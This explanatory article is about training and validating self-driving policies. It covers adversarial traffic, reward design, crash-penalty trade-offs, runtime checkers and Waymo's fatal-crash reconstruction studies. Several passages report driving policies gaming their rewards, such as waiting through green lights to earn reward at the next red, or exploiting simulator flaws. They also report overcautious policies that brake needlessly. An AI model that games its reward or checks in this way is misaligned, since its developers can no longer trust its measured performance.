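One generated crash shows why deleting uneventful steps helps. A car cut in and forced the self-driving car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes and caused the crash. At ten decisions a second, 28 uneventful steps separated the two moves. If the credit for the crash faded by 5 percent per step, only about 24 percent of it would reach the cut-in. With those steps deleted, the two moves are adjacent and 95 percent would reach the cut-in.

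In this experiment, the traffic earned a reward for each crash. The method deleted 99.3 percent of all steps from the training data, including every step of 80.5 percent of the runs. The traffic then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on the full data made no progress.

The deletion is safe only if the risk estimate identifies every moment that matters. An estimate that covers only the next second is reasonable for a car cutting in on a highway, but it would miss a driver's decision to pass a row of parked vans at full speed, which may matter three seconds later.

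### Correcting for the extra danger

Traffic trained to cause crashes gives a wildly exaggerated crash rate. Feng and colleagues correct this with importance weights. Each test run receives the weight

W = product over all steps of P(u | s) / q(u | s)

where P(u | s) is the probability that a real driver in situation s makes move u, and q(u | s) is the probability that the trained traffic makes it. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

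Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in dangerously once in 1,000 encounters, and the trained traffic does so once in ten. Each run with a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.1, or 0.01. Suppose also that the self-driving car crashes in 5 percent of cut-ins and never otherwise.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected cut-ins | 10 | 1,000 |
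| Expected crashes | 0.5 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.01 |
| Estimated crash rate | 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.00005 | 50 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.00005 |

Both estimates are the same on average, but a developer who ran 10,000 tests in natural traffic would probably see no crash at all.

In the researchers' basic simulation, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and once in 310 in the trained traffic. Estimating a crash rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence, takes about 30 crashes of equal weight. Reaching that precision took 190 million runs in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the number of runs needed fell only about 2,100-fold, because the crashes had unequal weights and the estimate needed nearly 300 of them.

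| Test | Runs needed in natural traffic | Runs needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

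The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster comes from the last two rows, which depend on easier conditions. The real car drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles. Even the accelerated method would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the researchers used a simplified model of natural traffic. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests did not cover perception errors. None of the tests varied the weather. A speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 times is better supported, but it does not count the simulated driving needed to train the traffic.

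The correction is also accurate only if the model of natural driving is accurate. If real drivers cut in twice in 1,000 encounters and the model assumes once, the true crash rate in the example is double the estimate, and further tests in the same simulator won't reveal the error. Feng and colleagues built their main model from large sets of recordings made in Michigan.

The traffic's reward favoured precise estimates of the crash rate. When the traffic learned only from runs it had produced itself, it could avoid types of crash that were hard to measure, which made the estimated rate too low. The researchers solved this by collecting all the training data with a fixed rule, under which the most threatening vehicle makes its dangerous move with a probability of 1 percent.

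### Learning from other people's crashes

The dangerous scenes described so far come from simulations or from altered recordings of ordinary driving. Developers can also start with real crashes that happened to other drivers, so the self-driving car still doesn't have to hit anything. There are millions of these crashes a year in the United States alone.

Someone has to work out the movements in a crash from the evidence in a police report. For example, a report might describe 12.8 metres of skid marks and a pedestrian struck 9 metres along them. If the car slowed at 7 metres per second squared until it stopped, it was travelling at √(2 × 7 × 12.8), or 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), when the skid began. It hit the pedestrian 3.8 metres before stopping, at about 7.3 metres per second (16 mph).

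The crash report probably doesn't record when the pedestrian came into view. If the driver took one second to react, the car was 22.4 metres away at that moment, and if the driver took 1.5 seconds, it was 29.1 metres away. In the 22.4-metre version, which is harder, a policy that brakes after half a second stops in 19.5 metres, 2.9 metres short of the pedestrian, so the crash was avoidable even then. A developer can build both versions and several in between, then change the pedestrian's speed or remove the van. This turns one crash into many practice scenes, though most of them are guesswork.

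Other records require less guesswork. Many cars store a few seconds of their own speed and braking data before a crash, but not the movements of the other road user. Dashcam video shows how both moved, but the software has to estimate distances from a single moving camera. An error of 10 percent at 20 metres puts the other car 2 metres out of place, which can turn a collision into a miss in the reconstruction. People also tend to share clips of spectacular crashes online rather than the far more common minor ones.

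Roadside sensors avoid some of these problems because they record everyone's movements from outside the vehicles. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from CCAT, a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit where such sensors record the position and speed of everything from cars to pedestrians. The data support simulations at Mcity, the university's test track. An intersection like this will record many more near misses than crashes, and each recording of a near miss includes the swerve or braking that prevented the crash.

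The measured gains come from data other than reconstructed crashes, though training on such crashes could plausibly help. Bronstein and colleagues used simulated failures, and Zhang and Li altered recorded traffic. Feng and colleagues built their traffic model from everyday driving and used police crash reports for a supplementary video. Real crashes may be more useful for revealing types of danger nobody thought to simulate than for supplying many examples. Developers also use reconstructed fatal crashes to test finished systems.

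### When a policy sees too much danger

A policy trained mostly on dangerous situations can overreact in ordinary ones. Suppose recorded drivers brake hard beside a parked van once in 1,000 passes, and the developer repeats those moments 100 times in the training data. Hard braking now accounts for 100 of 1,099 examples. If the car's sensors cannot detect whether anyone is behind the van, the policy may learn to brake hard in about 9 percent of passes instead of 0.1 percent. On a real road, this unnecessary braking would increase the risk of rear-end collisions.

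The distortion is much smaller when the danger is visible. A policy should brake for a visible pedestrian in the lane however often the example appears in the training data, so repeating it does no harm. Choosing scenes by what happened next causes problems when the policy must act before its inputs indicate the outcome.

Lu and colleagues found some evidence of excessive caution. They trained the same methods on all scenes, on the hardest tenth and on the hardest hundredth. The first three columns of figures show the distance covered across all test scenes, as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

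| Training scenes | Distance: cloning | Distance: closed-loop imitation | Distance: BC-SAC | BC-SAC failures, hardest 1% | BC-SAC failures, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 99.6% | 95.3% | 3.72% | 3.35% |
| Hardest 10% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 87.6% | 2.59% | 2.81% |
| Hardest 1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 75.0% | 3.61% | 3.38% |

All three methods covered less distance as the training scenes became harder. BC-SAC, whose reward did not include progress, slowed down most. It was also less safe when trained on the hardest hundredth of scenes than on the hardest tenth, even in the hardest test scenes. A lack of data may partly explain this, since the smallest training set had only 40,000 scenes. BC-SAC's distance also varied greatly between training runs.

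Bronstein and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let some of the surrounding cars react. On busy scenes, the policy trained on a mixture of mostly hard examples collided in 1.16 percent of runs, compared with 1.47 percent for the policy trained on a random tenth of the data. But the first policy covered only 75.5 percent of the distance the human drove, compared with 84.6 percent for the second. The researchers could not explain the difference. Neither study counted needless braking directly, and a shorter distance can also reflect sensible caution.

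The policy trained only on the hardest tenth of the data did no better on easy recordings than the one trained on a random tenth, and sometimes did worse, particularly at staying on the road and on its route. The simplest remedy is to mix in easy scenes. When Bronstein and colleagues added the easiest tenth, the overall failure rate fell from 3.10 to 2.94 percent, although this policy also trained on twice as much data.

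Importance weights are a more exact remedy, but they worked badly in training. In one version, the software drew at least 75 percent of its examples from the hardest of the ten groups. At 75 percent, full correction gives each of those examples a weight of 0.1 / 0.75, or 0.13. If the other nine groups share the rest equally, their examples each get a weight of 3.6.

| Correction | Collisions | Any failure |
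|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06% | 2.88% |
| Partial | 1.47% | 3.36% |
| Full | 1.99% | 3.93% |

Using weights to correct fully for the oversampling of hard scenes led to more collisions than training on a random tenth of the data, which had a collision rate of 1.50 percent. Estimating the true crash rate requires these weights, but in training they cancel the intended emphasis on hard scenes, and the few easy examples with large weights add noise. A milder version, with nearly equal sampling and slightly more emphasis on the groups the policy handled worst, had the study's lowest failure rate, 2.83 percent. It was the best of 15 such variants, so some of its lead is probably luck.

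Matching scenes with no pedestrian, like those that kept Luo and colleagues' model from braking everywhere, deal with needless braking more directly.

Another approach gives the policy a learned forecast of whether it is about to break a safety limit, without changing the mixture of scenes. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) reports that this raised success rates and reduced safety violations on Waymo's public recordings and nuPlan. The benefit depended on the learning algorithm and the data set.

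## Choosing what to reward and penalise

A policy can learn to drive too timidly because of its reward, as well as because of its training scenes, which is what happened with BC-SAC. Training pushes a policy to maximise its reward, so the sizes of the rewards and penalties determine how much crash risk it will take for a little more progress.

### The price of a crash

Suppose a policy receives +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for running out of time. If crossing junctions more boldly raises the share of runs that arrive by two percentage points and the share that crash by one, the average reward changes by 0.02 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = +0.01. Training therefore favours the bolder style, although it adds one crash for every two extra arrivals. With a crash penalty of 1,000, an extra percentage point of arrivals still adds 0.01 to the average reward, but an increase in crash risk of only 0.01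 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, cancels that gain.

Cornelisse and colleagues used this reward, and their pure self-play policy rushed. Its position along the road differed from the recorded driver's by 13.3 metres on average, compared with 5.6 metres for the policy that also used a little human data.

A very large crash penalty can also stop a policy from learning to drive. Suppose a half-trained policy arrives in 90 percent of runs and crashes in one of 1,000. With a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1,000 for crashing, its average reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A parked car gets 0, so training can teach the policy to stay parked, and it then gets no more practice.

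Large penalties also make the training signal noisy. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that if crashes have probability p and penalty r, the variance of the reward is roughly p · r². For the half-trained policy this is 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000. Measuring its average reward to within 0.01, the value of one percentage point in the arrival rate, takes about 10 million runs. With a penalty of 1, it takes fewer than 1,000. Most batches of runs contain no crash and push the policy towards riskier driving, and then a batch with a single crash pushes the weights hard the other way.

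Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that to keep the crash probability below p, the penalty for a crash must be much larger than 1/p. For a target of one in a billion, that is much more than a billion. Their calculation assumes that crashes are as rare in training as on the road. Adversarial scenes make crashes more frequent and the training signal clearer, but they also increase the penalty's overall effect. If crashes are 100 times as common in training as in real traffic, a penalty of 10 has roughly the effect that a penalty of 1,000 would have at the real crash rate.

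### The crash rates that published rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how much crash risk published reward functions would accept. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. For each reward function they compared three trips: the car arrives, crashes halfway or stays parked. They then found the probability of success p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

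R(parked) = p · R(arrives) + (1 − p) · R(crashes)

They converted this into a distance:

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The 0.5 accounts for the half trip before the crash. For a 10-kilometre trip with rewards of 0 for parking, +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, p is 0.5 and the result is 15 kilometres per crash. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises the result to about 10,000 kilometres. American drivers had one police-reported crash per 860,000 kilometres in 2024, and the penalty would have to be about 86,000 to require the same of this car.

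Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Rewards for progress can easily have this effect. If a car earns one point per kilometre and loses three for a crash, crashing after five kilometres leaves it two points ahead of a parked car. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, which they say should not be judged by real-world standards.)

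These break-even points don't predict how safely a trained policy will drive. A policy trained with a lenient reward may drive much more safely than the reward requires, because many crashes can be avoided without losing any progress. The survey covers published research, so it doesn't establish what rewards companies use for the cars they put on the road.

A small crash penalty keeps an untrained policy moving, which gives researchers a reason to use one. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a trip worth $20 to its passenger would break even at a 1 in 580,000 risk of death. In the United States, about one in 18 million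 five-mile drives involves a fatal crash, so even with this reward, a policy could drive far more dangerously than average and still score above zero.

### Hints that backfire

Many rewards also include hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues found such hints in 13 of the 19 publications. One hint was a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

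Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report in *CaRL* that an older reward, from a system called Roach, led some policies to wait at green lights in the CARLA simulator. It rewarded the car at every moment for driving at the right speed, which at a red light is zero. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, so these policies learned to wait through the green light to get the reward for standing at the next red. Most of them eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

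In *CaRL*, the policy earns reward only for the percentage of the route it completes. Lesser violations such as speeding multiply that progress by a factor below one, so the policy can still exceed the limit to avoid a crash. A collision ends the run and subtracts a further point. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the amount of driving in each training update, the driving score with the Roach reward fell from 34 to 2 because the policy got stuck standing still on many routes. With CaRL's simple reward, the score rose from 21 to 38, and a later version trained for 300 million steps reached 64.

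This reward would still fail Knox and colleagues' test, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 points, after losing one for the crash, while a parked car scores none. Jaeger and colleagues chose the small penalty deliberately, so that the reward would not punish the policy for starting to drive. Their results show that a lenient reward can train a much better driver in simulation, but such a reward is a poor guide to whether that driver is safe enough.

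### Braking too little and braking too much

A crash penalty alone doesn't determine how hard a car should brake. In another version of the parked-van scene, the car is again travelling at 30 mph, a pedestrian has frozen 25 metres ahead and braking begins after half a second, but now another car follows 10 metres behind. Its driver reacts one second after the first car starts braking, then slows at 7 metres per second squared.

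| Braking of the self-driving car | Pedestrian | Car behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | Hit at about 19 mph | No contact |
| 5 m/s² | Car stops 0.3 m short | Stops 1.7 m behind |
| 7 m/s² | Car stops 5.5 m short | Hits the self-driving car at about 15 mph |

Smoothness conflicts with safety in the top row. Without a penalty for harsh braking, the ride may be jerky, but if the penalty is too large, the car brakes too gently and hits the pedestrian. Knox and colleagues argue that a minor penalty with the correct weight would have almost no effect on collisions, because the penalty for a collision is so much larger. A comfort penalty is therefore too large if it changes whether the car hits the pedestrian.

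The bottom row shows how caution can lead to a collision from behind. A reward that ignores rear impacts does not favour 5 over 7. However, a 0.3-metre margin is too small to rely on, so a sensible reward would allow some risk of a rear impact, which is likely to do less harm than hitting a pedestrian.

If the "pedestrian" is a plastic bag, hard braking causes the rear impact for nothing. Suppose that hitting a person costs 1,000 and a needless hard stop costs 1 on an empty road. Braking is then worthwhile whenever the chance q that the object is a person satisfies

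q · 1,000 > (1 − q) · 1

which means any chance above about 0.1 percent. With a car close behind, a needless stop might cost 20, and the threshold rises to about 2 percent. If the developer raised it to 10 percent for a smoother ride, the car would drive into an object that had a 5 percent chance of being a person. A neural network does not carry out this calculation, but training with these costs pushes it towards the same choices. The mix of scenes also moves the threshold, since oversampled danger leads to needless braking.

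Caution can also block traffic. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, a regular Waymo passenger recalls sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. A human driver would often get past by breaking a rule. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, says in the report that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

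### Driving like people or obeying the law

Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when nobody is coming. In October 2020, a Tesla software update let some of its cars do the same. *Tesla recalls 54000 models with FSD Beta for rolling stop functionality* (Hill, 2022) reports that a car would roll through at up to 5.6 mph only if it met seven conditions. CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature* describes the feature as part of an "Assertive" driving profile, in which cars also kept smaller gaps and changed lanes more often.

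Tesla decided to disable the feature after two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall covered 53,822 vehicles (NHTSA, 2022). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues", as reported in Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but this is weak evidence of safety because the company had first released it to a limited group of early users.

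The seven conditions and the speed range show that engineers programmed this behaviour. Tesla could therefore switch it off with another update, as Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains. A cloned policy that has learned to roll through stop signs has no such switch, so the developer has to remove rolling stops from the data, penalise them in further training or block them with a separate rule. A policy can also learn to break a rule in a way no human driver demonstrated, as the simulated cars in Tartu did when they drove around the stop line.

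Waymo's recent changes are harder to classify. Ludwick told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was necessary for expanding in busy San Francisco. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. The law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a human driver would. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) attributes the new style to adjusted programming. Neither report explains whether engineers wrote new rules, changed a reward or retrained on different recordings.

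Other incidents in Bindley's report may not be intentional. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign. The car may have learned that such turns are acceptable, or it may have failed to detect the sign. Ludwick would not comment on individual cases. A claim that a Waymo rolled through a stop sign is second-hand, and the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

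Adding the law to a reward is difficult. Knox and colleagues point out that legal penalties come in different units, including fines, lost time and prison, and that they vary by region. A reward that counted only fines would not have penalised the illegal turn in San Bruno, because California police could not ticket a car without a driver at the time.

### Limits instead of penalties

Instead of fixing a penalty, a developer can fix a limit on risk, as Booher and colleagues did with CIMRL. In another form of constrained learning, the developer sets an acceptable crash rate d, and the software finds the penalty λ that achieves it. A common method updates the penalty after each round of training:

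λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

Here C is the measured crash rate and η sets the step size. With a limit of 1 crash in 1,000 runs and an η of 10,000, the penalty rises by 40 if the policy crashes in 5 of every 1,000 runs. If the rate later falls to 0.5 in 1,000, the penalty drops by 5. A beginner can therefore start with a small penalty, much as Knox and colleagues recommend.

Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can meet it and still be very dangerous in one place. If 1 percent of runs include a blind junction, a policy that crashes in 10 percent of those runs and nowhere else still meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider the remaining chance of unsafe states unacceptable and add a short-term limit to the long-term one. The goals can also pull the network's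 weights in opposite directions during training. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, calculate separate updates for efficiency and safety and combine them to reduce the conflict. They report almost no safety violations in simulated multi-lane traffic.

A stricter method restricts each action. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, calculate in advance the best achievable chance of never colliding after each possible action. The policy may choose only actions above a threshold, such as 0.99. In an invented situation with this threshold, the choice might look like this:

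| Action | Best chance of never colliding | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.999 | Yes |
| Brake moderately | 0.995 | Yes |
| Keep speed | 0.970 | No |
| Accelerate | 0.900 | No |

The policy can then choose moderate braking to keep making progress, but it cannot accelerate, however large the reward. If every action falls below the threshold, the car takes the safest one. Bouton and colleagues allow some risk because, they warn, an absolute ban can leave a car with no permitted action.

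Their threshold is weaker than it looks, because each figure assumes that the car will take the safest actions from then on. If the car instead makes ten choices in a row that each carry a 0.9 percent risk, the total risk is about 9 percent. The figures also depend on how other people are modelled. The simulated pedestrian walked at 1 metre per second, give or take 1, so the calculation did not cover a child running at 3 metres per second.

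Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the safety limits out of learning. Their learned policy chooses a desired speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. A planner that does not learn then looks for a path that fits these choices, and it rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at about that time. This can ensure safety only if the predictions are right, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it always does.

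### A separate checker in the car

Developers can also use software to check the finished plan while the car is driving. In August 2026 Waymo described an independent validation layer, an AI-based system that checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks one of these or risks a collision. Waymo calls it non-negotiable for expanding driverless service safely, but gives no figures for how many bad plans it stops or how many good ones it rejects.

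Such a checker can catch a plan that runs into a detected car, leaves the road or needs more grip than the tyres have, even when nobody knows why the network produced the plan. It cannot protect a pedestrian whom its own sensors and software have missed, and it may approve a plan that is safe only if a cyclist moves as predicted. Driving past a row of parked vans at 30 mph may break no rule until somebody steps out, when it may be too late to stop.

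The benefit of a checker depends on whether it and the planner fail for different reasons. Suppose the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 10,000 trips and the checker misses 1 percent of those plans. If the failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million trips. If half of the dangerous plans involve a person whom neither system detects, the checker only halves the risk, to about one dangerous plan every 20,000 trips.

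False alarms matter here too. A car that makes ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a checker that wrongly rejects one plan in 100,000 would interfere about every three hours. A checker that strictly enforced every traffic law would also keep the car behind the delivery truck. Waymo's layer uses reinforcement learning and methods inspired by generative AI, which may help it handle exceptions to the rules. But a learned checker can make mistakes as hard to explain as the planner's.

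### The case for a single network

Developers of pure end-to-end systems have good reasons to avoid extra layers. A checker can use only what its designers chose to represent. If it receives only bounding boxes and speeds, it might reject a swerve that the network planned because the camera image showed a distracted pedestrian. Developers also have to write more rules by hand as they discover new situations. Waymo accepts part of this argument, since it has replaced many specialized modules with fewer, larger models and prefers to learn from data what is relevant.

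The evidence from simulation is mixed. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, a planner with hand-written rules scored 73 and their learned policy scored 64. But the rule-based planner had advance information about the type of dangerous situation ahead, which no car on a real road would have. Both planners also received exact positions instead of camera images, so the comparison provides little evidence about end-to-end driving.

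Waymo objects to pure end-to-end networks mainly because people cannot easily find out how they reach their decisions. That makes failures harder to diagnose, but not more frequent. Human drivers cannot fully explain their decisions either, and society judges them largely by their records. Even with an end-to-end network, if it outputs a planned path, a developer can add a checker that rejects dangerous paths before the car follows them. A developer who leaves the checker out avoids its false alarms, but must rely on the network alone to reject a dangerous plan.

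## Judging whether the trained system is safe enough to release

Before a company lets a car drive with nobody behind the wheel, it needs to know how often the car is likely to hurt someone. The worst crashes are too rare for the company to find this out by driving the car with a supervisor on board and counting the crashes.

### How many miles would prove it

If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r, a developer needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

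e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 / r

In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the distance as 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars ten and a half years of driving day and night at 30 mph. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. The distance also grows as human drivers improve. At NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, it is 294 million miles without a death.

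All those miles would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that supporting claims about deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the same software drives the whole distance, but developers keep changing it. If every update reset the count, no version would ever reach 275 million miles, but if the count were never reset, older results could obscure a bad new version. Suppose a company's older software drove 200 million miles with 2 serious crashes, and a new version drives 10 million miles with another 2, about as many as human drivers would have. The combined rate of 4 crashes in 210 million miles would still be 91 percent below the human rate,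 even though the new version was no safer than a person.

More frequent events take fewer miles to measure. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. But driving those miles on public roads would still put other people at risk. Most of the evidence available before release therefore comes from simulation. Feng and colleagues' specially trained traffic can make such tests a thousand times faster, as long as its model of ordinary drivers is right.

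### Why a small path error proves little

Open-loop tests are the easiest to run because they need no simulator, and a developer can run millions of them overnight. But they don't measure how errors build up, and their usual score is an average, which can hide a fatal mistake.

Average error can rank a dangerous planner above a safe one. Suppose two planners are each tested on 1,000 recorded scenes. The first matches the human driver exactly in 999 of them. In the last, it hits the pedestrian beside the parked van without slowing down and ends up 7.9 metres from the human driver's position. Its average error is 0.8 centimetres. The second planner never hits anyone but is 10 centimetres off in every scene, so its average error is more than 12 times larger. Safe driving can also produce a large error, for example when a policy passes an obstacle safely on the right but the recorded driver passed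 on the left.

Real policies show the same disagreement. Of the three policies that Goff and colleagues compared at comma.ai, the cloned one had the lowest open-loop error, so a developer choosing by that measure would have released it, even though it usually failed to settle in its lane.

In closed-loop tests, a developer can count collisions directly and see whether the car recovers from its own mistakes. However, the results depend on the simulator and can include errors such as the false rear-end collisions of log replay. Open-loop tests can quickly catch gross faults, such as an update that makes the planner ignore stop signs, but a good score on them is only weak evidence that the system is safe enough to release.

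### A different simulator for the examination

A policy trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's flaws, and a test in the same simulator will score that as good driving. For example, the University of Tartu's policy ran red lights when it was tested in CARLA, a simulator it had not trained in.

Testing on new scenes in the old simulator solves a different problem, which is that the policy may have memorised its training scenes. The new scenes also become a less reliable test if the team keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a policy, all of which collide in 2 percent of scenes, and tests each one on the same 500 scenes. The average version collides 10 times, but the luckiest will probably collide only four or five times. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the collision rate will appear to have halved,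 even though that version is no safer than the others. Teams usually guard against this by holding back a final set of scenes and using it once, or by having somebody else keep it, as the organisers of NVIDIA's AlpaSim competition do.

Two simulators can also share a mistake, such as never having pedestrians turn back. Recordings of dangerous situations on real roads are a better source of unexpected events, and the most serious of these situations are fatal crashes.

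### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo collected the records of every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of its robotaxi area. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company's researchers replaced the human drivers with its software in simulations of those crashes.

The researchers obtained usable records for 92 of the 107 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed. They then left out roles the software could not take, such as motorcyclists and heavy lorries, as well as crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph or in places their map did not cover. That left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles to replace. Of these vehicles, 52 were initiators, whose unexpected moves led to the crash, and 39 were responders, which had to react to someone else.

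An outside engineering firm worked out the movements from police reports, photographs and the cars' data recorders. The firm did not know the purpose of the work or that it was for Waymo, which removes one obvious source of bias. Waymo then ran each case in its simulator, using its February 2021 software and a model of what its sensors would have detected.

If the dead driver had been speeding and Waymo's car was not, the car might reach the junction a few seconds later and miss the crash by luck. The researchers therefore moved the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. They ran each case five times and used the worst result.

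As the initiator, the Waymo car avoided all 52 crashes, and never needed to brake or steer hard to do so. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39, or 82 percent. Twenty of those 32 also needed no emergency manoeuvre. It avoided all ten crashes in which it had to respond to a pedestrian. In three responder cases nothing changed, because another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind just as it had hit the original car. The remaining four crashes still happened, at lower speeds:

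| What the other vehicle did | Impact speed, human | Impact speed, Waymo | Serious injury risk, human | Serious injury risk, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle turned left from a side road | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% | 37% |
| Oncoming car turned left | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% | 12% |
| Oncoming car turned left | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% | 0.7% |
| Oncoming car turned left | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% | 13% |

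The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence of safety because the test set contains only crashes that people caused. These drivers ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic, and software that obeys the lights and holds its lane will not repeat those mistakes. If the software could cause a crash in a way these drivers did not, such as by failing to detect an unusual vehicle, no case in the set would reveal it. Scanlon and colleagues say that the crashes may not represent those an automated fleet would have, and that the results are not a full estimate of the fleet's effect on safety.

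The responder results are better evidence, though the numbers are small. The system succeeded in all ten pedestrian cases, but at 95 percent confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The researchers reconstructed each crash only one way, so the study does not show what would have happened if the pedestrian had stepped out slightly later. They mostly did not know where the surrounding traffic had been, so the simulation may be missing vehicles that hid the pedestrian from the real driver. Where the records described the road surface, it was dry.

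All six researchers worked for Waymo and tested Waymo's software in Waymo's simulator. Nobody outside the company could rerun the study, because the software and simulator are private. The researchers also warn against judging the system by these 72 crashes alone, since engineers could end up fitting the design to them. Waymo's broader collision tests use thousands of situations.

### What a careful human would have done

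The people in the original crashes avoided none of them, by definition, so any system that avoids some, let alone 82 percent, will look better than they did. It is fairer to compare the system with how an alert driver would have done in the same position.

Waymo's first benchmark was a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and who is therefore better than many people on the road. Waymo compares its software with this model in thousands of simulated emergencies, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the comparison as the criterion for acceptance. The comparison covers both collisions in general and collisions that cause injury.

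The model's reaction time follows a straight line:

reaction time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the situation takes to go from ordinary to clearly dangerous. People react sooner to a car that swerves suddenly than to one that drifts. Waymo makes the test stricter or easier by changing the intercept, which amounts to choosing a person who reacts faster or slower as the standard.

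That choice can decide the result. In the parked-van scene, the pedestrian is 25 metres away. A driver who reacts in half a second stops 5.5 metres short, while one who takes a full second needs 26.2 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 9 mph. An automated car that hit the pedestrian at 5 mph would fail if compared with the first driver but pass if compared with the second.

The human driver model also starts each emergency at the same speed and position as Waymo's car. This isolates the quality of the reaction, but it hides poor anticipation. For example, if Waymo's software passes parked vans too fast, the modeled human starts at that speed too.

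Waymo's researchers applied NIEON, a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, to reconstructed fatal crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026). In the 16 cases that became emergencies, Waymo's software removed 93 percent of the serious injury risk and the model removed 84 percent. The software left less risk than the model in every case. The sample is small, but the result counters the objection that the software outperformed only drunk or distracted drivers.

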